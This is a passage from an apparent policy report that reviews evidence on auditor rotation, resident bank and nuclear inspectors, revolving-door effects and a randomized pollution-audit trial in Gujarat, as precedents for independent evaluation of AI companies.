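Singer and Zhang summarise the main findings. Cameran, Francis and colleagues found more abnormal accruals in a new firm's first three years than in later years, which suggests that new firms did worse audits. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta found that auditors became more cautious in their last three years. Livne and Pettinicchio found no change in earnings manipulation in the first year after rotation.

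Auditors might have become more cautious because a successor would soon check their work. They might also have known the client better by then. Or, having won their last renewal, they might have had no reappointment left to lose. All three explanations fit the figures, but only the first two concern how well new or long-serving auditors can audit.

Companies and audit firms also bear the costs of rotation at different times. Cameran, Francis and colleagues found that audit fees and effort were higher before a compulsory change. If a firm charges more before it leaves, comparing fees only before and after the change will make its successor look cheap.

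In 2006 Italy added a six-year limit for audit partners to its nine-year limit for audit firms. Horton, Livne and Pettinicchio (2020), in *Empirical Evidence on Audit Quality under a Dual Mandatory Auditor Rotation Rule*, used data from 2006 to 2012 to separate the effects of the two limits. They studied 227 companies and 150 compulsory partner changes. The audit firm also changed in 76 of these, and in the other 74 a new partner from the same firm took over.

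A change of audit partner was associated with a 26% to 36% fall in the abnormal part of reported earnings. Changing the firm as well brought no further improvement. Share prices also responded more strongly to profits after a change of partner, as if investors trusted the figures more, but changing the firm weakened that response.

Horton and colleagues warn against treating these results as a case for changing only the partner. Every partner in their data knew that a rival firm would eventually take over the client and might expose poor work, and that prospect may be why partner rotation worked. They point out that Gipper and colleagues found little benefit from partner rotation in the United States, where companies don't have to change audit firms. But Italy and the United States differ in many other ways, including how strictly regulators and courts police auditors, and Italy never had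 a period with partner rotation alone. The data therefore cannot show whether firm rotation is useless or essential.

### What it costs to change firms

Singer and Zhang cite a 2003 General Accounting Office estimate that getting to know a new client could add as much as 20% to the cost of a first-year audit. Gipper and colleagues found that, in the 431 changes of firm in their American data, the new auditor worked many more hours in the first year but charged much less. Auditors made up for most of the discount and the extra work over the next few years. PCAOB inspectors were more likely to find faults with these first-year audits. Most of the changes were probably voluntary, so some of the faults may reflect difficult clients rather than the new auditor's inexperience with them.

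Gerakos and Syverson (2015), in *Competition in the Audit Market*, estimated the wider cost of a firm rotation rule in the United States. They inferred from companies' past choices how much each company valued one audit firm over another, then calculated how much value companies would lose if they had to switch. The estimated loss was in the billions of dollars, and was larger for shorter permitted terms.

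That estimate shows why companies oppose rotation, but it does not fully measure the costs and benefits. A company may value its auditor for knowing the business or for being easy to deal with. The estimate counts the loss of either quality as a cost, although investors would welcome a less accommodating auditor. It also leaves out any gain to investors from more reliable accounts.

Investors did not seem to expect such a gain. Singer and Zhang cite work by Reid and Carcello on ten events between 2011 and 2013 that made an American rotation rule more or less likely. Share prices tended to fall when the rule became more likely and rise when it became less likely. Shareholders may have thought rotation would improve the accounts, but not by enough to justify the extra audit costs they would have to pay.

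Firm rotation also requires other firms to choose from. Four firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) dominate the audits of large companies, and they carried out 86% of the audits in Horton and colleagues' Italian data. A bank that must replace one of the four has three left. If two of those sell it services that its auditor may not provide, only one can take the job without giving up other work. AI companies that had to rotate their outside evaluators might have just as little choice.

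Rotation could weaken or strengthen the four firms' dominance. The European Commission hoped it would create more openings for smaller rivals. *Auditor Concentration after a Regulatory Experiment*, a seminar paper on the EU rule, points out that frequent bidding may instead favour firms with the most resources to attract new clients. A large company may also swap one of the four for another.

More bidding also gives companies more chances to choose a lenient auditor. "Increased Audit Competition Leads to Opinion Shopping," in *Accounting Today*, reports on research suggesting that firm rotation could encourage companies to look for an auditor who will approve their financial controls.

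### Why the measured effects are so small

Florio reviewed 128 studies of compulsory rotation published between 2000 and 2022. Up to 2015, favourable and unfavourable results were roughly balanced. Since then, favourable ones have slightly outnumbered the rest in Europe, Australasia and the Middle East. Results still depend on the country, the kind of rotation, the measure of quality and the method. In the Middle East and Africa, for example, most studies use questionnaires, which record opinions of rotation rather than its effect on accounts. A count of results is therefore weak evidence of how well rotation works, and Florio concludes that no single rule would suit every country.

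The results may be mixed because rotation does very little, at least when only the partner changes. Gipper and colleagues interpret this more favourably, suggesting that five years may be too short for quality to decline, or that American courts and regulators may already keep auditors careful. If the short limit is responsible, the rule is working even though nothing changes when a new partner arrives. Their data cannot distinguish these possibilities because every company in the sample was under the same limit.

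The measures may also be too crude to detect a real effect. In response, Gipper and colleagues say they could have detected a yearly change in accruals as small as 0.07% to 0.09% of a company's total assets. That rules out a large effect on accruals, but accruals may be a poor measure of audit quality, however precisely they are measured. The clearest signs of a benefit come from measures closer to the auditor's task. Companies announce more corrections after a new partner arrives, and errors at Andersen's former clients ended sooner. The usual measures are therefore weak enough to explain some of the missing effect, but probably not all of it.

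The third explanation is deterrence, which would take effect before the successor arrives. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an auditor gains 3 by approving a doubtful figure, because the client stays, but loses 10 if a successor exposes it. A colleague from the same firm might expose it one time in five, for an expected loss of 2, so the auditor approves the figure. A rival firm might expose it half the time, for an expected loss of 5, so the auditor refuses. The rival then finds nothing to correct, so a researcher who looks for corrections after a change can miss the rule's benefit.

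The evidence for deterrence is mixed. Italian auditors are more cautious in their final years and put in extra effort before leaving, which is consistent with deterrence. According to Horton and colleagues, research in China also found better audits around the time of a compulsory partner change, although Chinese audits have two responsible partners and only one rotates. In the United States, however, departing partners work fewer hours in their last two years, when they should be most worried about what a successor will find. Shadowing may explain part of that drop. Horton and colleagues also found no improvement in the final year of an engagement in Italy, even though a rival firm was about to take over.

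A better test would compare companies with and without a firm rotation rule, because deterrence could affect every year of an auditor's term. South Korea, which required firm rotation from 2006 to 2010, comes closest to allowing this comparison. Some studies there found better accounts after the rule began, while another found no significant improvement. The rule applied to the whole market at once, so other events in those years could have caused any change in the accounts.

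## Resident inspectors in banks and nuclear power plants

Government inspectors at the largest American banks and at every operating US nuclear power plant watch the same company all year, often from desks on its premises. Company auditors, by contrast, leave when they have finished the year's accounts. Charnock and colleagues cite both industries as precedents for placing outside evaluators inside AI companies.

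### Why inspectors stay

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American reactors, used to send inspectors to plants from its regional offices. *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation For Maintaining Objectivity Of Resident Inspectors*, a 1983 report by the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), found that those inspectors had spent only about a quarter of their time at plants, and much of that time reading records instead of watching work. The NRC stationed its first 20 resident inspectors at plants in 1978. Thompson and Slider (1980) studied the programme's first year and a half and found that the agency already relied less on records, because residents could watch the work themselves.

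Large banks present a similar problem because their loans, trades and borrowing change every day. Supervisors who visited only once a year would have outdated information for most of the year.

But continuous presence makes inspectors more likely to become familiar with the people they inspect. A chemical weapons inspector might visit the same plant two or three times in seven years, while a resident inspector may talk to the same managers several times a week. Residents also need those managers' help. An examiner can demand any document but has to know it exists, and people volunteer less to someone they dislike. Resident nuclear inspectors live in the communities around their plants, so the people they inspect may also be their neighbours.

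Both industries pay for their own supervision. The NRC must recover nearly all of its budget through fees, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, charges the banks it oversees. The money goes to the agency, and unlike a company that hires its own auditor, a power company cannot replace a resident inspector it dislikes.

### Teams for the largest banks

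The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, consists of a Board of Governors in Washington and 12 regional Reserve Banks. In 2010 it created a programme to supervise the financial companies whose failure would do the most damage. According to GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2017), the programme then covered 13 companies, each with its own dedicated team. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervised nine of them, including Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase. Other teams examined a single issue across several companies, so the Federal Reserve could compare a dedicated team's judgement with theirs.

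The Federal Reserve and the OCC require the officials who manage the supervision of a large bank to rotate every five years, according to American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks, rotates the examiners who lead inspections of large banks. At a small bank, it lets nobody lead more than two examinations in a row. But its case managers, who oversee the supervision of a large bank without always working there, may keep the same bank for years.

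In November 2024, GAO's *Escalating Supervisory Concerns* recommended a rotation rule for these case managers, and the FDIC disagreed. GAO repeated the recommendation in a letter published in 2026. It argues that case managers can form close relationships with a bank's executives even without being stationed there, and that they have more power than many examiners who do rotate. Examiners had told GAO about potentially inappropriate informal meetings between case managers and banks, and managers who overrode examiners' assessments without adequate support.

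These accounts suggest a problem, but GAO did not test whether case managers became more lenient the longer they stayed. Rotation rules also did not prevent the bank failures that prompted GAO's review. Silicon Valley Bank, which the Federal Reserve supervised, and Signature Bank, which the FDIC supervised, collapsed within days of each other in 2023.

Another way to limit contact is to have inspectors work off site. The OCC planned to take its examiners out of large banks' offices, but Joseph Otting, then its head, dropped the plan in early December 2017, according to American Banker's *Fed faulted for failing to do more to prevent regulatory capture*. The move would have reduced casual contact while keeping examiners who knew the bank, but they would have learned less than they did on site.

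### A year's wait before joining the bank

In 2004 a Senate investigation into money laundering at Riggs Bank in Washington revealed that the OCC's lead examiner there had later taken a job at the bank. Congress responded that year with a cooling-off period for senior examiners (12 U.S.C. 1820(k)). For one year after leaving the agency, a senior examiner may not knowingly accept pay from a bank they examined, whether as an employee, officer, director or consultant. According to the Federal Register's *One-Year Post-Employment Restrictions for Senior Examiners* (2005), the restriction also covers the bank's holding company and certain related businesses. An examiner who violates it can be removed from the new job, barred from the banking industry for up to five years and fined up to $250,000.

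The ban applies only to someone who served as a bank's senior examiner for at least two of their last 12 months at the agency. Under the Federal Reserve's version of the rule in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), the role must take up a substantial part of the person's work and involve routine contact with the bank's staff. A specialist who checks one part of the bank's business would not normally count. The ban also does not cover a lead examiner who moves to other duties and resigns 11 months later, or one who goes straight to a rival bank they never examined. In 2016, the Federal Reserve partly addressed this gap by extending a one-year wait to deputies and team leaders.

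Nobody knows how well the ban works, partly because the agencies have kept poor records. GAO found in 2017 that the Federal Reserve did not systematically collect the employment data it needed to carry out its own policies on the revolving door, the movement of staff between regulators and industry. American Banker's *OCC needs better processes for avoiding regulatory capture* describes a similar weakness in the OCC's data on conflicts of interest.

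The FDIC had a promising alternative in reviewing departing examiners' past work for signs of lost independence. This back-check can cover people the ban misses. But according to RegReport's *Report outlines risks of 'regulatory capture'* (2020), the FDIC had no process for finding out where departing examiners were going, so it could not tell whose work most needed review.

### Deference at the New York Fed

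After the 2007–2009 financial crisis, the New York Fed asked David Beim, a Columbia Business School professor, to find out what had gone wrong with its supervision. His 2009 report, based on interviews with staff, described excessive deference to banks and an office where people feared contradicting their superiors. One person told him they had seen capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

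If that account is typical, a five-year rotation rule comes far too late. Familiarity in the usual sense takes longer than three weeks to develop, so the newcomer was probably seeing habits the office already had. A replacement would learn them from the same colleagues.

Beim later told Congress that the New York Fed had suffered from "weak" regulatory capture, meaning that deference kept it from strictly enforcing its requirements. GAO notes that some scholars reserve "capture" for cases in which an industry deliberately influences its regulator. Deference alone would not meet that definition, but a bank benefits from a timid supervisor even if it did nothing to cause the timidity.

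Carmen Segarra's allegations made the problem public. In 2011 the New York Fed hired Segarra, a compliance lawyer, and assigned her to its team at Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman had no proper company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. By her account, her superiors pressed her to change that finding and dismissed her in May 2012 because she refused. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations, and ProPublica and the radio programme This American Life published excerpts in September 2014.

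On one recording, the New York Fed's senior supervisor at Goldman described a deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander as "legal but shady". The team raised some questions with Goldman, but afterwards one member worried that pressing too hard might discourage Goldman from disclosing such things in future. A resident inspector who depends on a company's openness has a reason not to press it hard about what it discloses.

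The New York Fed rejected the allegations about the integrity of its supervision and said it had fired Segarra entirely because of her performance. Goldman said it had long had a comprehensive approach to conflicts of interest. A federal judge dismissed Segarra's lawsuit in April 2014 without resolving the factual dispute, ruling that the law she relied on did not cover her claim.

The recordings are good evidence of what the supervisors said to one another, but the published excerpts come from a small part of the team's work at one bank, and Segarra chose when to record. They contain no sign of a bribe or a promised job. They also illustrate a limit of rotation. Segarra was the kind of newcomer a rotation rule is supposed to provide, with relevant expertise and no history with the bank's managers, but by her account she quickly found a problem and more senior people overruled her.

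The New York Fed had already reorganised its supervisors after Beim's report, with the stated aim of promoting unbiased analysis. The Federal Reserve's programme for the largest companies also moved some decisions from the team at the bank to a committee of officials from the Board and several Reserve Banks. Staff gained ways to take their views directly to Board officials. The committee and the direct access to Board officials are a better remedy than shorter postings for the weakness Segarra described, because they make it harder for one local manager to suppress a finding.

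In 2017 GAO judged that this structure made decisions more transparent, but that the four Reserve Banks applied it inconsistently because of gaps in guidance and monitoring. Moving decisions upwards can also make it easier for lenient senior officials to overrule strict examiners, a risk that the FDIC examiners' complaints illustrate.

### The same bank under two agencies

Rotation usually replaces one inspector with another from the same agency. American banking law has produced unusually good evidence on what happens when the agency changes instead. A state-chartered bank answers to both its state's banking department and a federal agency, either the Federal Reserve or the FDIC. At many of these banks, the two agencies take turns conducting the main examination, which happens every 12 or 18 months.

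*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) used this fixed alternation between state and federal examinations to compare the two kinds of supervisor. Comparing state-supervised banks with federally supervised ones would be misleading, because weak banks might choose the regulator they expect to be more lenient. Under the alternation, both supervisors examine the same bank, and neither side picks the order to suit the bank's condition. If ratings regularly worsen after federal examinations and recover after state ones, the likely cause is the change of supervisor.

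Supervisors rate a bank's capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk on a scale from 1 (best) to 5. Agarwal and colleagues found that federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. State supervisors partly offset this by upgrading banks more often. Under federal supervisors, banks also reported worse assets, lower profits and more capital relative to their risks, which suggests that federal examiners made them acknowledge losses sooner than they otherwise might have.

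Strict ratings are not necessarily accurate, so the researchers also looked at what happened to banks later. Where state supervisors were more lenient relative to federal ones, more banks failed and fewer repaid the government aid they had received during the financial crisis. This suggests that federal examiners were not merely harsh.

The gap seems to have arisen mainly because state supervisors gave more weight to the local economy. A state official may hesitate to push a bank into cutting its lending during a local recession. Differences in staff and money also seem to have played some part. Agarwal and colleagues found no support for the idea that state supervisors were lenient because they hoped for jobs in banking.

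The study shows that the choice of agency can matter a great deal even when both agencies employ trained professionals and use the same rating scale. Replacing one state examiner with another would not have removed a preference that came from the state agency itself. But the study did not follow individual examiners over time, so it does not show that personal familiarity is harmless. It also covers periodic examinations, not resident teams at the largest banks.

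Alternation may hide part of the difference between state and federal supervisors. A state supervisor who knows that a federal one will examine the same loans next year has a reason to be careful, as does an Italian audit firm about to be replaced by a rival. State supervisors working alone might therefore be more lenient than the study suggests.

### Whether future employers reward leniency

Critics of the revolving door argue that an examiner who hopes to work for a bank will go easy on it. But banks may also want to hire people who are good at finding problems, because such people can help them avoid trouble with regulators. An ambitious examiner would then have a reason to be strict.

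In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) used published CVs of American bank regulators to examine whether banks hire regulators as a reward for leniency or for their skills. They found that more regulators left for private jobs when enforcement was intense. If banks mainly rewarded leniency, one might expect the opposite. They prefer an explanation they call "regulatory schooling", in which time at a regulator teaches skills that banks value. If they are right, regulators still have a questionable incentive to support complicated rules, which make their knowledge worth more.

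This evidence is indirect. Tougher enforcement makes banks need more compliance staff, so departures could rise even if the banks hired the most lenient regulators. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (DeHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) examined individual behaviour more directly. It traced the careers of 336 lawyers at the SEC, the stock market regulator, who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. Overall, the results fit the view that lawyers with private careers ahead of them pursued cases more aggressively, but there was some evidence of leniency among lawyers based in Washington.

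The clearest evidence of favouritism comes from credit rating agencies, private firms that judge how likely companies are to repay their debts. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, studied analysts who went to work for companies they had rated. They compared the analysts' ratings with another agency's ratings of the same companies, and found that analysts inflated their future employer's rating before they moved. They found no sign that the same analysts inflated other companies' ratings.

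These findings are compatible, because a reputation for skill helps someone find a job anywhere in the industry, while a favour only helps with the company that receives it. The ban in section 1820(k) fits this pattern reasonably well, because it blocks a quick move to the bank an examiner supervised but leaves the rest of the industry open. A ban on all banking jobs would remove some of the reward for being a good examiner and probably make examiners harder to recruit.

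The comparison is limited because rating agencies take fees from the companies they rate, while bank supervisors cannot lose a bank's business in the same way. A study that matched each examiner's findings to their next employer would be more convincing, but it would need the employment records that GAO found missing.

### How the NRC judges its residents

The NRC's resident programme grew quickly after the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979. By 1981 every operating plant had a resident, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*. Residents walk through the plant, watch maintenance and tests, respond to accidents and equipment failures, and receive complaints from workers. Congress worried as early as 1980 that frequent contact with a plant's staff could make residents less objective. NRC (1999) describes the agency's response, which included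 a limit on postings.

The NRC's definition of objectivity rules out hostility towards a company as well as favouritism. Under guidance that GAO reproduced, supervisors were supposed to look for patterns in an inspector's behaviour, not isolated events. A good sign was that the inspector independently checked what the company said. Warning signs included accepting unsupported claims and defending the company when the NRC criticised it.

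Some of the guidance's other criteria favoured inspectors who generally agreed with regional managers about how serious an event was and who supported the NRC's final decisions. These criteria could reveal an inspector who had become too close to a plant. But if the managers were too lenient, an inspector like Segarra who objected would look less objective than one who kept quiet.

The NRC also bars certain employees from owning shares in nuclear companies. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025), the agency's internal watchdog, reported that 11 employees had recently admitted to holding banned investments. In its completed investigations, it found no evidence that any of them had worked substantially on matters involving those companies, and the employees sold the investments.

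### From three years to ten

The NRC has lengthened the maximum posting three times, and since the 1990s the main reasons have been money and staffing.

| Limit adopted | Maximum posting | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1981 | Three years | Protecting objectivity |
| 1981 | Five years | No sign of a problem, and two or more residents at many sites |
| 1997 | Seven years | Budget pressure, when the NRC confirmed the limit in 1998 |
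| 2025 | Ten years | Difficulty filling posts |

In 1983 GAO opposed all compulsory moves. The NRC estimated that relocating would cost each resident an average of $7,700 more than the government reimbursed, and it had not yet enforced the five-year limit because it feared that many would resign. The fear had some basis, since annual losses of reactor inspectors rose from 3.5% to 17% when the NRC began reassigning regional inspectors to plants. Replacements needed 18 to 24 months of training.

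Residents told GAO that they needed one to two years to get to know a plant. That would be 20% to 40% of a five-year posting, compared with 10% to 20% of the ten years allowed today. Some residents also said that isolated faults they noticed early on later formed a pattern that led them to deeper problems.

As a cheaper solution, the NRC asked Congress for permission to pay resident inspectors more when they moved. It expected this to add between $280,000 and $800,000 a year to a programme that cost $11.4 million. The Senate agreed, but the final bill left the provision out. Other parts of the government had objected to giving one small group of federal workers better terms than everyone else.

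GAO instead recommended that the NRC encourage residents to move without requiring it, and check their objectivity in other ways. It suggested changing a resident's supervisor every three years, having supervisors visit monthly and sending residents to other plants for about two weeks at a time. One resident said that some judgements, such as whether a plant is clean enough, are easier for someone who has seen other plants. These measures address lost perspective directly and let the NRC keep an inspector's knowledge of the site.

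GAO's case depended partly on the NRC's finding that objectivity had not been a significant problem, and on Canada's experience. Canada had kept two residents at each plant for about 20 years without compulsory moves, and had not identified a case of lost objectivity. But GAO acknowledged that the NRC's tests of objectivity were limited. Inspectors who have stopped noticing faults are hard to detect, so the absence of known cases is weak evidence that inspectors stayed objective. GAO also interviewed only 21 residents, and did not choose them at random.

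The NRC kept a limit but did not solve its staffing problem. In 1997, when it raised the limit from five years to seven, it reported that residents had less experience than in the past and that departures from the programme had risen in each of the previous four years (NRC, 1997). It then ruled out an early return to five years because of its budget (NRC, 1998).

### The decision to allow longer postings

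By 2024 the NRC employed 119 resident inspectors at 57 locations. That year it began allowing senior managers to reassign an inspector to the same plant, even without a break. Managers could consider whether other qualified people were available and whether the plant's leadership had changed. The second factor makes sense because new executives can end a close relationship between the inspector and the plant's management, just as a new inspector can, although most of the plant's staff may stay the same.

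The new policy soon led to a complaint about an inspector who had completed a posting at one plant, spent several years on other NRC work involving its owner, and then become the resident at a neighbouring plant with the same owner. The inspector general found that the assignment broke no rule, but warned that inconsistencies between NRC manuals could create the appearance of a conflict of interest. One manual still set a flat seven-year limit, while another allowed exceptions. In response, the NRC removed the flat limit, according to a later report by the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025).

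In September 2025 the NRC's commissioners raised the general limit to ten years, still with exceptions. *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042* (2025) argued that requiring residents to move at least every seven years made the posts hard to fill. NRC staff had concluded that other safeguards would detect any loss of objectivity.

To support the change, NRC's *Benchmarking* compared the programme with those of other government agencies and reported that none was concerned about objectivity. The Department of Energy does not limit how long its on-site representatives stay, and most spend their whole career at one facility. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees nuclear weapons sites, dropped its limit in 2022 because it considered keeping posts filled more important. These examples show that other agencies accept the risk, but not that the risk is small. Several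 of the programmes, including those for diplomats and naval investigators, are also poor comparisons because their staff do not regulate a company.

Besides allowing longer postings, the commissioners opened the posts to people with science backgrounds or equivalent experience, not just engineers (Safford, 2025, *Staff Requirements*). Residents who finish a posting can now normally work from home for up to three years before having to move. This addresses much of the hardship that GAO described in 1983 without keeping the same inspector at the plant, so it weakens the case for a longer limit. The commissioners asked for a later assessment of whether these changes improve recruitment and retention, but because they adopted the changes together, it will be hard to tell which one helped.

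The shortage is partly a hiring problem. In December 2024, the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Recruiting and Retention Activities* found that the agency was good at keeping staff with scarce skills but could recruit better. Hiring took an average of 148 days, according to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*, and a third of employees could already retire. A ten-year limit reduces the number of vacancies but not the time it takes to fill them.

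Aird (2026), in *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025*, reported that seven resident offices were less than 90% staffed in 2025, an improvement on previous years. An office with two posts falls below that level if one is empty for about ten weeks. The NRC also missed its target for "Resident Inspector Objectivity through Diverse Experience". It blamed the government shutdown late in the year and expected to recover in 2026. Still, it missed the target in the same year that it relied on other safeguards to justify longer postings.

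### Fewer visitors from outside

In March 2026 the NRC approved broader changes to reactor inspection. Each operating plant will keep at least two residents, but regional inspectors should need to visit less often because the residents are there, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC adopts ROP updates* (2026). The NRC also expects to record fewer findings of very low safety significance, because it has changed its test for whether a finding is more than minor. In June it also applied the ten-year limit to residents at plants that make nuclear fuel (NRC, 2026).

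Visiting regional inspectors bring specialist knowledge and lack a resident's daily ties to the plant's staff, so they can notice what the resident has come to accept. Reducing their visits while lengthening residents' postings weakens two protections against familiarity. The second resident offers some protection, but less if both have worked at the plant for years.

The changes could also give residents more experience elsewhere. If routine checks at their own plant take fewer hours, the NRC can send them to inspect other plants and charge those plants for the time. This would resemble the temporary assignments that GAO recommended in 1983, but the NRC would need enough residents to cover the plants they leave.

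## Experiments and field studies of who inspects whom

The NRC lengthened its inspectors' postings without measuring how accurately they reported what they saw. Measuring that requires back-checks, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues arranged at factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes their two-year trial, which also tested what happens when the inspected party no longer chooses or pays its inspector.

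### Auditors whom the polluters hired

In 1995 farmers sued Gujarat's government for failing to stop factories from dumping waste into an irrigation canal, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which helped fund the trial. In response, the state's High Court ordered highly polluting plants to undergo a yearly environmental audit. The regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, was responsible for about 20,000 plants and had too few staff to inspect them all. Most audited plants hired and paid a private audit firm. The firm's team visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and reported to both the plant and the regulator.

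As safeguards, the system required audit teams to have relevant degrees and get a new certificate every two years, and limited each team to 15 plants a year. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, compared with the ten years the European Union allows company auditors. A firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate.

Even so, the plants, the auditors and the regulator all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. A plant could reportedly buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200). Plants still under this system during the trial said they paid 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors probably did not take all the readings they reported. The regulator gave the reports only a cursory review, and industry asked the court to scrap the audits because the regulator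 did not act on them.

The three-year limit could not solve this problem because the plant also chose the next auditor. A plant that had to change auditors could look for another lenient one, and an auditor that lost a client could use its reputation for leniency to win a new one.

### What the trial changed

The trial covered 473 plants, mostly textile factories, in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. In 2009 and 2010, 233 randomly chosen plants operated under a new system, while the other 240 stayed under the old one.

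Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random at the start of each year, and the plants had to use them. A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually about ten days later, measuring the same pollutants at the same places. The auditors knew that these back-checks could happen but not when.

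In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Even a 20% chance of a back-check is a serious risk for an auditor who lies routinely. If each of ten false reports had an independent 20% chance of a back-check, the chance that all ten would escape one would be 0.8^10, or about 11%.

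Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old system. The researchers did not warn the auditors or give the results to the regulator, so they could compare the auditors' honesty under the two systems.

### How often auditors reported falsely

The clearest evidence concerns particulates, the fine solids in smoke. Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, but back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors also reported 73% of plants as being between 75% and 100% of the limit, while only 19% of the back-check readings fell in that range.

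Duflo and colleagues considered two innocent explanations for this clustering. Plants might have cleaned their smoke just enough to pass, or the regulator might have set a limit that most plants could barely meet. In either case, the back-check readings should also have clustered just below the limit. Plants also knew audit dates in advance, so some may have run their filters only for the auditor. That could explain lower readings, but it is unlikely to explain why nearly three quarters of them fell in the same narrow band.

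Across all pollutants, 29% of the readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new system cut that share by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some false reporting evidently continued, since auditors still reported 39% of particulate readings in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

Nine audit firms worked under both systems at once in the first year, and 15 did in the second. These firms reported more violations at the plants the researchers had assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them, so the new system did not succeed just by attracting more honest firms. The firms knew how to measure pollution, but their reports depended on who had hired them and whether anyone would check. The researchers also compared the same firms' readings directly with back-checks and found a difference in the same direction, but the sample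 was too small to rule out chance.

The finding also bears on a dispute about whether auditors' bias is deliberate. Duflo and colleagues cite the psychologist Max Bazerman and others, who argue that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests cannot stay impartial, however hard they try. In Gujarat, much of the bias seems to have been a business decision, which new incentives could largely reverse. Unconscious bias could still affect company audits, where auditors spend much longer with a client and make harder judgements.

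About 30% of the plants under each system filed no audit report in a given year, which could distort the comparison if those plants differed from the ones that filed. The researchers adjusted for differences they could observe, and the main findings on false reporting held.

### Which plants became cleaner

More accurate reports could give plants a reason to pollute less. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants under both systems and found that it was, on average, 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new one (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the economists' research network, J-PAL, puts the reduction at 28%.

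Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the drop in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could also be due to chance. The improvement came mainly from the dirtiest plants, many of which seem to have polluted less while still breaking the law.

The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern, since an honest report was unlikely to bring a severe penalty for a plant only slightly over the limit. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution above ten times the limit, more than 70% of its responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off the plant's power. For readings less than one and a half times the limit, the figure was under 10%.

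The average reduction depends heavily on a few extreme readings. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell by almost half. They think the extreme readings were genuine, because they came from plants with histories of violations and other high readings.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. They warn that the figures depend on strong assumptions about the harm pollution does, and that their estimate of the plants' clean-up costs is incomplete.

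### Which part of the new system mattered

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together because they had too few plants to test each one separately, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed to the improvement. They also assigned auditors afresh each year, a form of rotation that gave an auditor little reason to expect to return to the same plant. In the favour calculation from Section 1, the trial reduced what a plant could offer (*b*) and the chance of meeting again (*d*), and made lying riskier for the auditor (*c*).

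Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. A flat fee would do little good if plants could still choose the most lenient auditor. With back-checks alone, a reputation for leniency would still help an auditor win business. Random assignment at the old price would not cover the cost of the measurements, and without back-checks a plant could secretly bribe its assigned auditor. This reasoning is convincing, but the trial did not test it.

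The bonus for accuracy began a year into the new system, so there is some separate evidence of its effect. Pollution reported under the new system fell during the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus started. The bonus is the most likely cause, but this conclusion assumes that nothing else affecting these reports changed at the same time.

The evidence on back-checks is weaker. When the colleges began back-checking plants under the old system, auditors who had recently had a back-check reported more accurately at other plants under that system. They may have realised that someone could now check their work there too.

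### What Gujarat adopted

The regulator's leaders approved the changes in 2012 but also needed the High Court's permission, which came in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, so neither the plants nor the regulator's officials can choose them, and plants pay a fixed price. But 3ie reported in 2019 that the regulator had not introduced on-site back-checks and that its officials still only reviewed the written reports. A former official said the regulator had adopted only the suggestions that were "practicable" and kept the rest for later.

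Gujarat adopted a combination of measures that the trial had not tested on its own. If the trial's results came mainly from the fear of back-checks, the statewide reform may have achieved much less than the trial did.

Later evidence gives some reason for concern. In 2022 India's national auditor reviewed 26 environmental audit reports covering 2017 to 2019. According to CAG of India's *Other important issues*, a chapter of the resulting report, only six assessed a plant's total air pollution, and five of those got it wrong. Some of the environmental auditors' readings did not match the regulator's inspections or the plants' continuous monitors. The readings may have come from different days, so the mismatches do not prove dishonesty. Prompt back-checks could have helped settle the matter. The state had meanwhile abolished 223 of the regulator's posts, leaving 505.

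The blogger gulzar05 (2015) objected that nobody needed a long and expensive trial to learn that independent auditors are better than auditors chosen by the firms they audit, and that the old system was so bad that improving on it proved little. The objection has some force, so the 80% reduction is a poor guide to what reform would achieve in a better-run system. But the old system had looked reasonable on paper, with qualifications, penalties and a three-year limit, and the trial measured how badly those safeguards had failed. The blogger also accepted that the study helped to overcome resistance within the regulator.

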